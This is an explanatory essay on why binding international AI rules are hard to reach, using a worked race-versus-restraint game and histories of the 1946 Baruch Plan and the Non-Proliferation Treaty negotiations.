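# Obstacles to binding international rules on AI: national rivalry, corporate resistance and sovereignty

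## What binding AI rules would ask of states and firms, and why they might refuse

Binding international rules on artificial intelligence would use international law to limit how states, and the companies inside them, develop or use AI. Governments have met on the subject since 2023 and have produced declarations, codes of conduct and principles, but almost no law for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) describes the international response as fragmented and "overwhelmingly non-binding". He cites a 2024 United Nations count in which the seven wealthy states of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred other states had joined none.

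Proposals for binding rules differ widely in what they would demand. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, compared the risk thresholds and regulations in proposals made since 2023 and recommended a conditional treaty of their own. Martin and Kelly (2025), in *The Global Risk in Trump’s AI Action Plan*, make one of the more modest proposals, a narrow treaty on the conditions under which developers build frontier models and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds human ability across the whole range of problems. States would report on this work and let other parties verify their compliance. The treaty would not cover other AI. *Article VIII* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is much more demanding. It would restrict research that improves the methods for creating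 frontier models, research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, and advances in making AI chips.

Even under modest binding rules, a government would have to pass laws, collect reports from its most valuable companies and probably let outsiders see how those companies work. A company would have to disclose what it is training, answer to auditors and perhaps hold back a product, whether or not a competitor abroad did the same.

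### Treaties, soft law and domestic law

A state's legislature and regulators make domestic law, and its courts enforce it. A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It binds only the states that consent to it, and it usually applies to companies through the domestic laws each state passes to carry it out. Soft law covers declarations, principles and voluntary pledges, which create expectations but no legal obligation.

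Many lawyers distinguish only between binding and non-binding rules. In *Hard vs. Soft Law*, Shaffer and Pollack (2010) prefer a scale that the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal adopted. It has three dimensions: how far a rule obliges, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives a third party to interpret or apply it. A pledge to develop AI responsibly scores low on all three, while a treaty that forbids training runs above a stated amount of computing power without a licence, and sends disputes to a tribunal, scores high. Many real agreements fall in between, and a treaty can be fully binding yet too vague to change anything.

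States often have good reasons to choose the softer forms. Soft law is quicker to agree and easier to revise when nobody knows how a technology will develop, and it takes less authority away from governments. But it is less credible, because states signal that a promise is serious by calling it binding, and breaking a binding promise damages a state's reputation more. Soft law also does not always lead to hard law. Shaffer and Pollack show that states unhappy with existing rules sponsor new ones to undermine them, especially when powerful states disagree about who gains and who loses. Some scholars of climate treaties think this kind of conflict matters more than free-riding.

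On a scale from hard to soft law, Martin and Kelly place the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention at the hard end, the UN climate convention and Paris Agreement in the middle, and the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations at the soft end. They explain the differences by arguing that binding duties become harder to agree on as the interests at stake grow, the risk becomes more diffuse or uncertain, and verification becomes more difficult. They concede that all three conditions are unfavourable for AGI.

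### From negotiation to compliance

Delegates first negotiate a treaty's text. Some forums require consensus, so any participating state can block a decision. States then sign the treaty, which in most major treaties signals little more than an intention to join. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join, but it does not yet have to carry the treaty out.

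A state that has signed a treaty takes on its obligations by ratifying it, which means formally telling the other parties that it agrees to be bound. Approval at home is a separate step and usually comes first. In the United States, the president normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present before ratifying. Even after a state ratifies, the treaty may have no force, because its text sets a condition for taking effect, commonly a minimum number of ratifications. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, requires ratification by 44 named states. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

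Compliance is the last and longest stage. Governments change their laws, file reports, admit inspectors where the treaty provides for them, and respond when another party cheats. Most treaties also let a state withdraw after giving notice. A government that dislikes a rule therefore has many chances to refuse it, and refusing early has milder consequences and attracts less attention than openly violating the rule.

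### Who would have to comply

A few private companies build frontier AI. Most are in the United States, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their main competitors are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London institute Chatham House, puts reported private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and projected Chinese AI investment for 2025 at $98 billion. It says the two countries together outspend the rest of the world. Middle powers, states with real economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead in frontier AI, mostly worry about keeping access to the technology, which makes them less willing to accept strict rules. Most developing countries depend on American or Chinese systems. A treaty without the United States and China would miss most of the activity it was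 meant to govern. Even if both joined, the treaty would still depend on a few firms that decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it.

### Rivalry, corporate resistance and sovereignty

Rivalry here means refusing rules out of concern about another state. A government may believe an agreement would benefit it and still reject it because a competitor would benefit more. Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains, meaning how much a state gains compared with a rival. Suppose a treaty is worth 3 to one state and 5 to another. Both gain, but the first state may prefer no treaty if it expects its rival to turn the difference into military power.

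A freeze on AI development that sets identical limits would preserve whatever lead exists when it begins. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade curbs to obtain a mutual one. Concern about relative gains can also favour agreement. An earlier essay in Lawfare, a journal on law and national security, argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a military technology race is. In a close race, both powers would acquire the technology at about the same time, and the balance between them would hold. Together, the two arguments suggest that limits are easiest to agree between equals, so the two sides would also dispute how large the gap between them is.

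Companies resist binding rules because a rule that delays a frontier model greatly harms each of a handful of developers. The benefit, a somewhat lower chance of disaster, is spread across everyone alive, so few people will organise to obtain their share of it. Companies also hold most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out, so an official drafting a rule may have to rely on the firms it would restrain. Companies can also threaten to leave, and the threat can work even if no laboratory relocates. Chesterman notes that they tend to look for permissive jurisdictions and that regulators who move too fast risk driving innovation abroad.

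In principle an international rule weakens that threat, because it leaves companies fewer places to go. A company that fears its competitors more than its regulators might even want one. In September 2026 the leaders of rival AI firms called for restraint, and the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed new commitments from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written that month for the Council on Foreign Relations, thought that the industry's competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals in practice. This need not be hypocritical, because a firm can want a limit on the whole industry and still fight any rule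 that would bind it before its competitors.

Sovereignty is a state's claim to final authority within its own territory, and a sovereignty cost is the authority it gives up when it accepts outside rules, inspectors or judges. This loss is fairly small when a treaty only narrows a government's choices. It is larger when foreign officials may enter sites and examine records, and largest when an international body can interpret the rules or write new ones without the state's agreement. Because the loss depends heavily on how much authority is delegated, a state may accept a strict limit that it polices itself more readily than a mild one with outside inspectors.

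The United States and China both have objections of this kind. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China endorsed multilateral oversight at the same meeting, but Wilkinson and colleagues judge that Beijing cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential training processes and model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model.

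The obstacles overlap, and governments have reason to disguise one as another, since defending sovereignty sounds better than defending a company's profits. One way to tell them apart is to ask what change would end a state's refusal. The obstacle is rivalry if the state would sign once its rival accepted equal limits and could not evade them, corporate resistance if an exemption for its own industry would persuade it, and sovereignty if it would accept the same limits without inspectors and judges. China's objection to outside access could reflect rivalry, if Beijing fears that inspectors would carry secrets to American laboratories, or sovereignty, if it would turn away any outsider, however discreet.

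### Two-level games

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) described international bargaining as a two-level game, in which a government must satisfy both its foreign partners and its own legislature and interest groups. Negotiators reach a tentative agreement (Level I), which each side's constituents then accept or reject (Level II). A side's win-set is the set of agreements its constituents would accept. A deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely.

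Putnam calls this domestic approval "ratification". He includes any decision, formal or informal, that is needed to endorse or carry out the deal, and the people who make it may be bureaucrats, unions or interest groups. He doesn't confine the term to democracies. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. In this sense, an AI company could block ratification even after the formal vote had succeeded, by refusing to cooperate with a monitoring scheme its government had accepted.

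Putnam therefore distinguishes between voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise it could have kept, and involuntary defection, in which it meant to comply but could not. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress failed to ratify the change. Fear of such failures can stop a deal before anyone votes. Foreign governments also struggle to tell the two kinds of defection apart, especially as a government that cheats may blame domestic opposition.

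A narrow win-set, meaning that few possible deals would win approval at home, can also help a negotiator extract better terms, at the risk of getting no deal. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to find the treaty acceptable.

Domestic politics can also help governments reach an agreement. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany's chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national output, President Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan's prime minister Takeo Fukuda pledged new efforts to reach 7 percent growth. Putnam found that the bargain was possible only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted, for domestic reasons, the policy other countries were requesting, and foreign pressure gave that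 minority the influence it lacked. The prospects for binding AI rules therefore depend partly on whether some officials or firms in each capital already favour limits, even if they are losing the argument at home.

### A worked game

A simple example with invented numbers helps show how rivalry can defeat an agreement that both sides would prefer. Suppose two states each choose whether to hold back on frontier AI or to race. If both hold back, each gets 6. If both race, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. Any racing also brings a probability *p* of a catastrophe that takes 40 from each state, an expected loss of 40*p* each. The example is meant to show how the states' choices change with *p*. The table gives one state's expected result.

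| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 0 − 40*p* |
| Race | 10 − 40*p* | 3 − 40*p* |

In the right-hand column, where the rival races, the danger exists whatever a state does, and racing is better by 3 at every value of *p*. In the left-hand column, where the rival holds back, racing is better when 10 − 40*p* is greater than 6, which means when *p* is below 10%. Below 10%, racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, so both states race. At *p* = 5%, each then expects 3 − 2 = 1, when mutual restraint would have given each 6. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a bargain that fails because each side gains by breaking it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a paper for the RAND research institute, starts from a one-round version for the United States and China, in which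 cooperation yields the highest economic growth but the two powers still end up sabotaging each other.

The incentives change when *p* is above 10%. At *p* = 20%, a state whose rival holds back gets 6 by also holding back and only 10 − 8 = 2 by racing. If the rival races, it expects −8 from holding back and −5 from racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither side gains by switching on its own. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* defines it as a game in which each player wants to cooperate if the other cooperates and defect if the other defects. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race. In terms of the table, the stag-hunt and prisoner's-dilemma accounts differ over whether the danger outweighs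 the prize for racing alone.

In a stag hunt, restraint is the better bet only if the rival is likely enough to hold back too. Let *s* be the chance that it will. Holding back gains 40*p* − 4 over racing if the rival does the same, and loses 3 if the rival races. Restraint is therefore better when *s*(40*p* − 4) exceeds 3(1 − *s*), which simplifies to *s* > 3/(40*p* − 1). This threshold falls as the danger grows, but never to zero. A state must be at least 79% sure of its rival at *p* = 12%, 43% sure at 20%, and 16% sure at 50%.

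Now suppose the two states disagree about the danger. If one estimates *p* at 5%, the other at 20%, and each knows the other's view, the low estimate is enough to make both race. The first expects 8 (10 − 2) from racing if the other holds back, compared with 6 from holding back too. If the other races, it expects 1 from racing and −2 from holding back, so it races either way. The second considers the race very dangerous and would hold back if the first did. But it knows the first will race, so it races too, because it expects −5 from racing and −8 from holding back. By their own estimates, both would do better under mutual restraint.

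States have more reason to race if they care about relative gains. If each state subtracts half of its rival's result from its own, mutual restraint is worth 6 − 3 = 3 and racing alone is worth 10 − 20*p*, where *p* is the chance of catastrophe. Racing alone is then the better choice until *p* reaches 35%, because the rival's losses in a catastrophe offset part of the state's own.

### Is restraint rational for both powers?

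In November 2026, Martin and Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each state. The sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. The articles appeared in the week when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen and continue their dialogue on AI, as Liu and Widder (2026) noted in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*.

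The first claim is right about the outcome in the worked game, since both states prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing at every value of *p*. But each state chooses only its own policy, and restraint that is rational when both states practice it can be foolish for one state alone. When *p* is below 10%, each state has a reason to cheat, and above 10% each needs confidence in the other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) likewise argues that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is also constrained. Wagman proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two governments to trust each other.

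Martin and Kelly's earlier article appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that a risk of enormous harm justifies action even when its probability is uncertain. That argument could move the threshold. In the game, a state no longer gains by racing alone once the expected loss exceeds 4. If a catastrophe means a loss of 400 instead of 40, the expected loss reaches 4 at *p* = 1%, so states that estimate the danger at 5% and 20% would both do best to hold back if their rival does. Their disagreement no longer forces a race, but they still have to believe each other and agree on the size of the harm, which may be no easier than agreeing on its probability.

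In this example, restraint would be rational whatever the rival does only if a second racer added more than 7.5 percentage points of risk, since 40 × 7.5% equals the 3 that a state gains by joining the race. A second racer might add that much if competition makes both sides cut corners on safety, but not if the leading project carries nearly all the risk.

Much therefore depends on the second article's claim that verification can work. Under a treaty, the state that puts the danger at 5% gets 6 by complying, 8 by cheating undetected, and 1 if monitors catch it and its rival starts to race in response. With a chance *q* of detection, cheating yields an average of 8 − 7*q*, which falls below 6 once *q* passes two-sevenths, or about 29%. Monitoring that missed most violations could still deter even this state, which sees little danger, so a treaty could hold between governments that never agreed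 about the danger. This assumes that detection comes early enough for the rival to catch up. If a secret lead of a few months proved decisive, the risk of later discovery would not deter cheating.

Martin and Kelly wrote in 2025 that monitoring AGI development would be far harder than monitoring nuclear weapons. They compared it to controlling biological weapons, where peaceful and forbidden work look alike and cheating is hard to spot. Yet the Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties, and Martin and Kelly think it has arguably reduced the risk despite weak institutions and enforcement. That precedent supports the view that states will sign a treaty they cannot fully verify, but it is weaker evidence that such a treaty would stop them from racing for something as valuable as AGI.

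The game also treats each state as a single player that can carry out its decisions, an assumption Putnam attacked. Suppose the cautious state thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival's leader sincerely intends to hold back, and a 60% chance that a sincere leader could get the legislature, the agencies and the companies to comply. The chance of restraint is then 42%, just short of the 43% the cautious state needs, so it races even though it thinks the rival's leader is probably sincere. If the chance of compliance alone rose to 65%, the cautious state would hold back.

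## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

In January 1946, five months after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United Nations General Assembly created a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways to keep atomic energy peaceful, eliminate atomic weapons, and protect states that complied from states that cheated. The United States was the only country with the bomb and was offering to give it up on certain conditions. The Soviet Union sat on the commission while secretly building its own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the episode for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* because it was a rare case in which influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered surrendering it.

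### Why inspectors would not be enough

The American proposal began with a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the committee's five-member group of consultants, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, another member, did most of the drafting. In March 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out what historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

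*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* considered it unrealistic to rely on a simple promise not to use atomic weapons. It also rejected a promise backed by inspectors, because the materials that fuel a peaceful reactor can also go into a bomb. A state with its own atomic industry could therefore come close to having a weapon without breaking any rule, and its rivals, knowing this, would want to come just as close. The report concluded that inspection alone could not police this competition, and that the way to end it was to take the dangerous work away from nations altogether.

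An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that could make bomb material. Inspectors would not have to work out what a government intended to do with such a plant, because it would be a violation for anyone but the authority to run one. States could still do research and generate power under licence. The authority would also do its own research on explosives so that its staff could recognise misuse. Its plants would be spread across several countries, in what the consultants called a strategic balance, so that no state would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed.

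The plan had two technical weaknesses. The consultants relied partly on "denaturing", mixing another isotope into nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs. Other scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that it never worked as hoped. International ownership also could not reveal an undeclared plant. General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, told colleagues that August that any of the processes used at Oak Ridge, the American uranium works, would be easy to hide inside a large factory. The plan addressed this problem by controlling the mines, since a hidden plant would still need ore.

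American military planners were already sceptical. In *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission* (1946), an internal paper later published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that even a 99 percent effective inspection system would guarantee nothing. They doubted that any great power would trust foreign inspectors' reports, and objected that foreign inspectors in American plants would violate patent rights and commercial secrets. They still wanted the United States to lead the search for controls, because its centralised industry made it an ideal target for atomic attack.

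The consultants knew that they were asking their country to give up an advantage. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that the monopoly would disappear anyway and that international control would only end it sooner. The strength of that argument depended on how long the monopoly would otherwise last. Groves usually said twenty years. The Joint Chiefs expected a great power to need fifteen to twenty years to build a bomb without outside help, or five to seven with it. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

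### What Baruch changed

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. In Putnam's two-level game, Truman improved the odds of ratification at home by picking a negotiator whose terms were harder for the other side to accept. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. He left more of the mining and refining to private industry than they had, and made punishment for violations central to the plan.

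On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the commission that violators must face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" (Baruch, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy, so that no great power could use its veto to escape punishment for breaking the treaty. He argued that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which left no time for a long debate.

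Several Americans thought the veto hardly mattered. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they liked, including by war, whatever the Security Council did. The Joint Chiefs had made a similar point in January, writing that the other states would have to consult and agree on action outside a UN system that had broken down. Baruch was therefore asking the Soviet Union for a highly visible concession of little military value, and he had praised the idea so strongly in public that he could hardly drop it.

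The transition to international control mattered more. Baruch proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and penalties were in place. The consultants had already proposed giving up the bombs last, and two powerful senators, Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg, insisted on proceeding by stages. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, advised Baruch that the United States should accept no limit on production until inspection had been tested and found effective.

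Early on, the authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would reveal its deposits while the United States still had its weapons. The Joint Chiefs had recommended in January that the United States exchange no information on raw materials for the time being. Groves was secretly trying to corner the supply, and had claimed in December 1945 that an Allied trust controlled 97 percent of the world's uranium output.

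The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) show how little Baruch's team had promised in return. On 22 August, Admiral Richmond Turner reminded the delegation that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs, although the public seemed to think it had. Groves estimated that the stages would take at least five years. General George Kenney suggested that the UN's Military Staff Committee certify when each stage was complete, which he said "would have the merit of retaining the veto". His suggestion never became policy, but it would have let the United States veto its own disarmament when the Soviet Union was giving up the power to block punishment against itself.

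### Who disarms first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a counter-proposal on 19 June that reversed the order, putting disarmament before oversight. States would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would then organise the exchange of scientific information and oversee compliance, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so it alone would have had to disarm, before anyone had checked what the Soviet Union was building.

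Gromyko later denied that he wanted punishment only at the national level. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported him as saying in July that the Security Council could impose sanctions, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation could guarantee control. Moscow could have used its veto to block any sanctions against itself. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, a press report in Papers Past, the Dutch delegate Eelco van Kleffens answered with a list of earlier bans that states had broken, including one on poisoning wells.

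Each plan required the other side to go first, which was hard to accept because the rival might then back out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state gains 3 from a completed treaty but loses 4 if it takes the first step and its rival backs out. If *r* is the chance that the rival follows through, going first is worthwhile only when 3*r* is greater than 4(1 − *r*), which means that *r* must exceed four-sevenths, or about 57%. A smaller first step lowers this threshold. If the step risks a loss of only 0.4, *r* needs to exceed only about 12%.

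Stages were therefore sensible, but the first Soviet step could not be small, because a government that has disclosed its uranium mines and bomb plants cannot take the information back. Wallace compared the situation to a card game in which the United States was asking to see both Soviet cards before deciding whether to keep playing. The two cards were American ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and of Soviet uranium and thorium.

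Soviet officials also distrusted the authority itself. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised their delegation, thought any such body would probably be American in practice. The United States and its allies dominated the UN, so the veto was Moscow's main protection there. Foreign inspectors might also produce a list of targets for an American attack.

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, uses cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to describe a shift in the Soviet position. In October Skobeltsyn warned Molotov that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 9 November Stalin approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but these would operate within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The cables do not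 show that Stalin or Molotov expected or wanted an agreement.

On 30 December 1946 the commission voted ten to none to adopt a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where a Soviet veto could stop it. The New York Herald Tribune, in an article that appears in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, was too hopeful in describing the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union justified its abstention by saying that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, and the proposal was dead by early 1947.

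### What both governments did during the talks

Neither government slowed its weapons work while the diplomats met. The United States held its first postwar nuclear test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 July, seventeen days after Baruch's speech. A month later Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which moved the American programme from military to civilian control. Truman (1946) had asked for a civilian commission that could carry out international agreements immediately. But the act barred exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, which gave legislators another chance to block cooperation.

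Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. His scientists learned from spies and from an official American history of the wartime project, which the Soviet secret police translated and printed in 30,000 copies. Groves had supported the history's publication to justify the project's great cost and to define what could safely be made public. He wrongly believed it would be of little use to the Soviet Union.

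The American arsenal was much smaller than the public and most officials thought. One war plan from January 1946 called for 196 bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were. American leaders had thus been negotiating without knowing the size of their advantage, and they also badly underestimated Soviet progress.

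### Why the plan failed

The case against Stalin is strong. He had committed to building a bomb before the commission existed, opposed foreign missions on Soviet territory, and does not seem to have feared an arms race. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. This is one man's recollection, but it fits the Soviet government's actions at the time. Oppenheimer expected as much. John Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him telling Baruch's team in April that the plan was "entirely incompatible" with the Soviet system, and that the United States should make an honourable offer to find out whether Moscow was willing to cooperate.

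The American terms made that a poor test, because a government that sincerely wanted control could still have refused to reveal its secrets first to a rival that had not firmly promised to disarm. Hancock said at the August meeting that the delegation had no intention of compromising on its basic principles. Groves wanted the talks to show the world that Russia had had every chance to accept, so that Americans would support whatever came next. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 Washington was negotiating only for propaganda, and Moscow largely for propaganda and information.

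Better terms would probably have made a Soviet refusal more embarrassing without preventing it. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have been unacceptable to Stalin, because they would have shown the Americans where to strike at a time when several American generals and writers favoured a preventive attack. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" for reasons like this. They think only very different circumstances could have changed the outcome, such as equal military power on both sides, or Stalin's death in 1945 and a more accommodating successor.

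Rivalry was thus the main obstacle, and it also motivated much of what both sides said about sovereignty. The Soviet Union objected to foreign inspectors on grounds of sovereignty, but it also had a weapons programme to hide from them. Corporate resistance played little part in the plan's failure, as no powerful atomic industry was lobbying against it. American officers worried about trade secrets, but Oppenheimer thought the problem easier because no vested interests existed outside the United States.

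### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe find it somewhat encouraging that such a radical scheme became official policy. The shock of the bomb and the recent war made it seem reasonable, and scientists worked out its details and gave it public credibility. But support was fragile. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 turned many Americans against sharing control, and by 1947 even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks. Secrecy also distorted the debate. Groves could defend his twenty-year estimate because the scientists who disagreed could not argue with him openly. A government that had to judge an AI rival's progress from classified reports, or from what its own companies chose to disclose, could make the same mistake.

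The consultants' plan also depended on separating dangerous activities from useful ones, which is harder with AI. States owned and funded nearly all atomic work in the 1940s, and its economic value was still uncertain. Private companies develop most AI, and businesses around the world already use it. An authority that took over the dangerous part would have to decide which activities in that economy were dangerous. AI also has no obvious equivalent of uranium ore, which had almost no other use. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a monopoly on a dangerous technology, much as the weaker International Atomic Energy Agency succeeded while Baruch's authority was never created.

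Some of the differences that Zaidi and Dafoe list favour an AI agreement. They judged in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other and have less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did. Most of the other differences make agreement harder. Nuclear tests are easier to detect from outside than AI development. Everyone had also seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, whereas the worst dangers of AI may remain theoretical until it is too late to negotiate. The military value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having, so a state that is behind could not count on reaching a sufficient level.

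## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the fight over inspection

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments spread nuclear technology first and worked out how to control it afterwards. Under President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal of 1953, the United States supplied many countries with research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium, which can also fuel a bomb. In return, the recipients let American inspectors check that the uranium was still there. The Soviet Union and France then offered reactors of their own. In 1957 states founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote civil nuclear power and take on inspections. Unlike the authority Baruch had proposed, the IAEA owned no mines or plants. It used accounting, inspection and monitoring, together called safeguards, to check that no one diverted nuclear material to weapons. At first, safeguards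 covered only what a state had agreed to submit.

### Why the superpowers agreed

China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, gave the United States and the Soviet Union a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. According to VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Two* (2020), a teaching text from a Vienna research centre, the United States feared that nuclear-armed allies might drag it into a war it could not control, while the Soviet Union realised that several nuclear powers could soon share its borders. The countries with the skills to build a bomb within ten years included West Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden and India. A treaty that stopped them would leave the balance between the superpowers largely unchanged, so each had much less reason than in 1946 to worry that the other would gain more.

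The main dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union concerned West Germany. The United States had planned a NATO nuclear force that its allies would help to run, and Moscow saw this as a way of arming the Germans. Secret talks between Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, settled the matter at the end of 1966, according to Goldschmidt's *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*. Washington gave up the force, and Moscow accepted the American weapons already in allied countries. The superpowers then had to persuade other countries. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970.

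### The bargain, article by article

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises a state as a nuclear-weapon state only if it built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet this test. Under Article I they promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them. Goldschmidt, a French nuclear official who chaired the IAEA's board, thought they gave up nothing by promising this, because they had hardly ever wanted to share.

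Under Article II, the non-nuclear states that join the treaty promise not to receive, make or acquire nuclear weapons. The ban also covers nuclear explosives for civil engineering, which India and Brazil wanted to keep the right to develop. Rusk told Brazil's foreign minister that he could not see how a device that could move a mountain differed from one that could remove a city. Another article promised the non-nuclear states a share in the benefits of peaceful explosions, but this was never carried out.

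Article III requires the non-nuclear states to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The five nuclear powers do not have to accept them, but every party must insist on safeguards when it exports nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state.

Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to civil nuclear energy. West Germany understood this to include enriching uranium and separating plutonium, the two ways to make bomb material. George Bunn, one of the American negotiators, recalls in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006) that the treaty could not deny the Germans both if they were to join. In the week the treaty took effect, West Germany agreed with Britain and the Netherlands to enrich uranium together. The treaty thus accepted that a state could come close to a bomb without breaking any rule, the danger that the Acheson–Lilienthal plan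 had tried to remove.

In exchange, Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. It sets no deadline and lists no measures, partly because Washington and Moscow could not agree on which to include.

Article X lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must explain its decision to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it doesn't need their permission. The treaty's original term was 25 years, which a West German spokesman called "rather long". In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

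### Whose inspectors?

Euratom, the nuclear agency of the Common Market countries (France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg), already had its own inspectors. West Germany and Italy did not want the IAEA's inspectors as well, some of whom might be Soviet. The Soviet Union insisted on them because it wanted a treaty mainly to check that the Germans had no bomb. Gromyko dismissed Euratom's checks as verification "en famille". The United States could not satisfy both sides, so the identical drafts the superpowers presented in August 1967 left out the inspection article.

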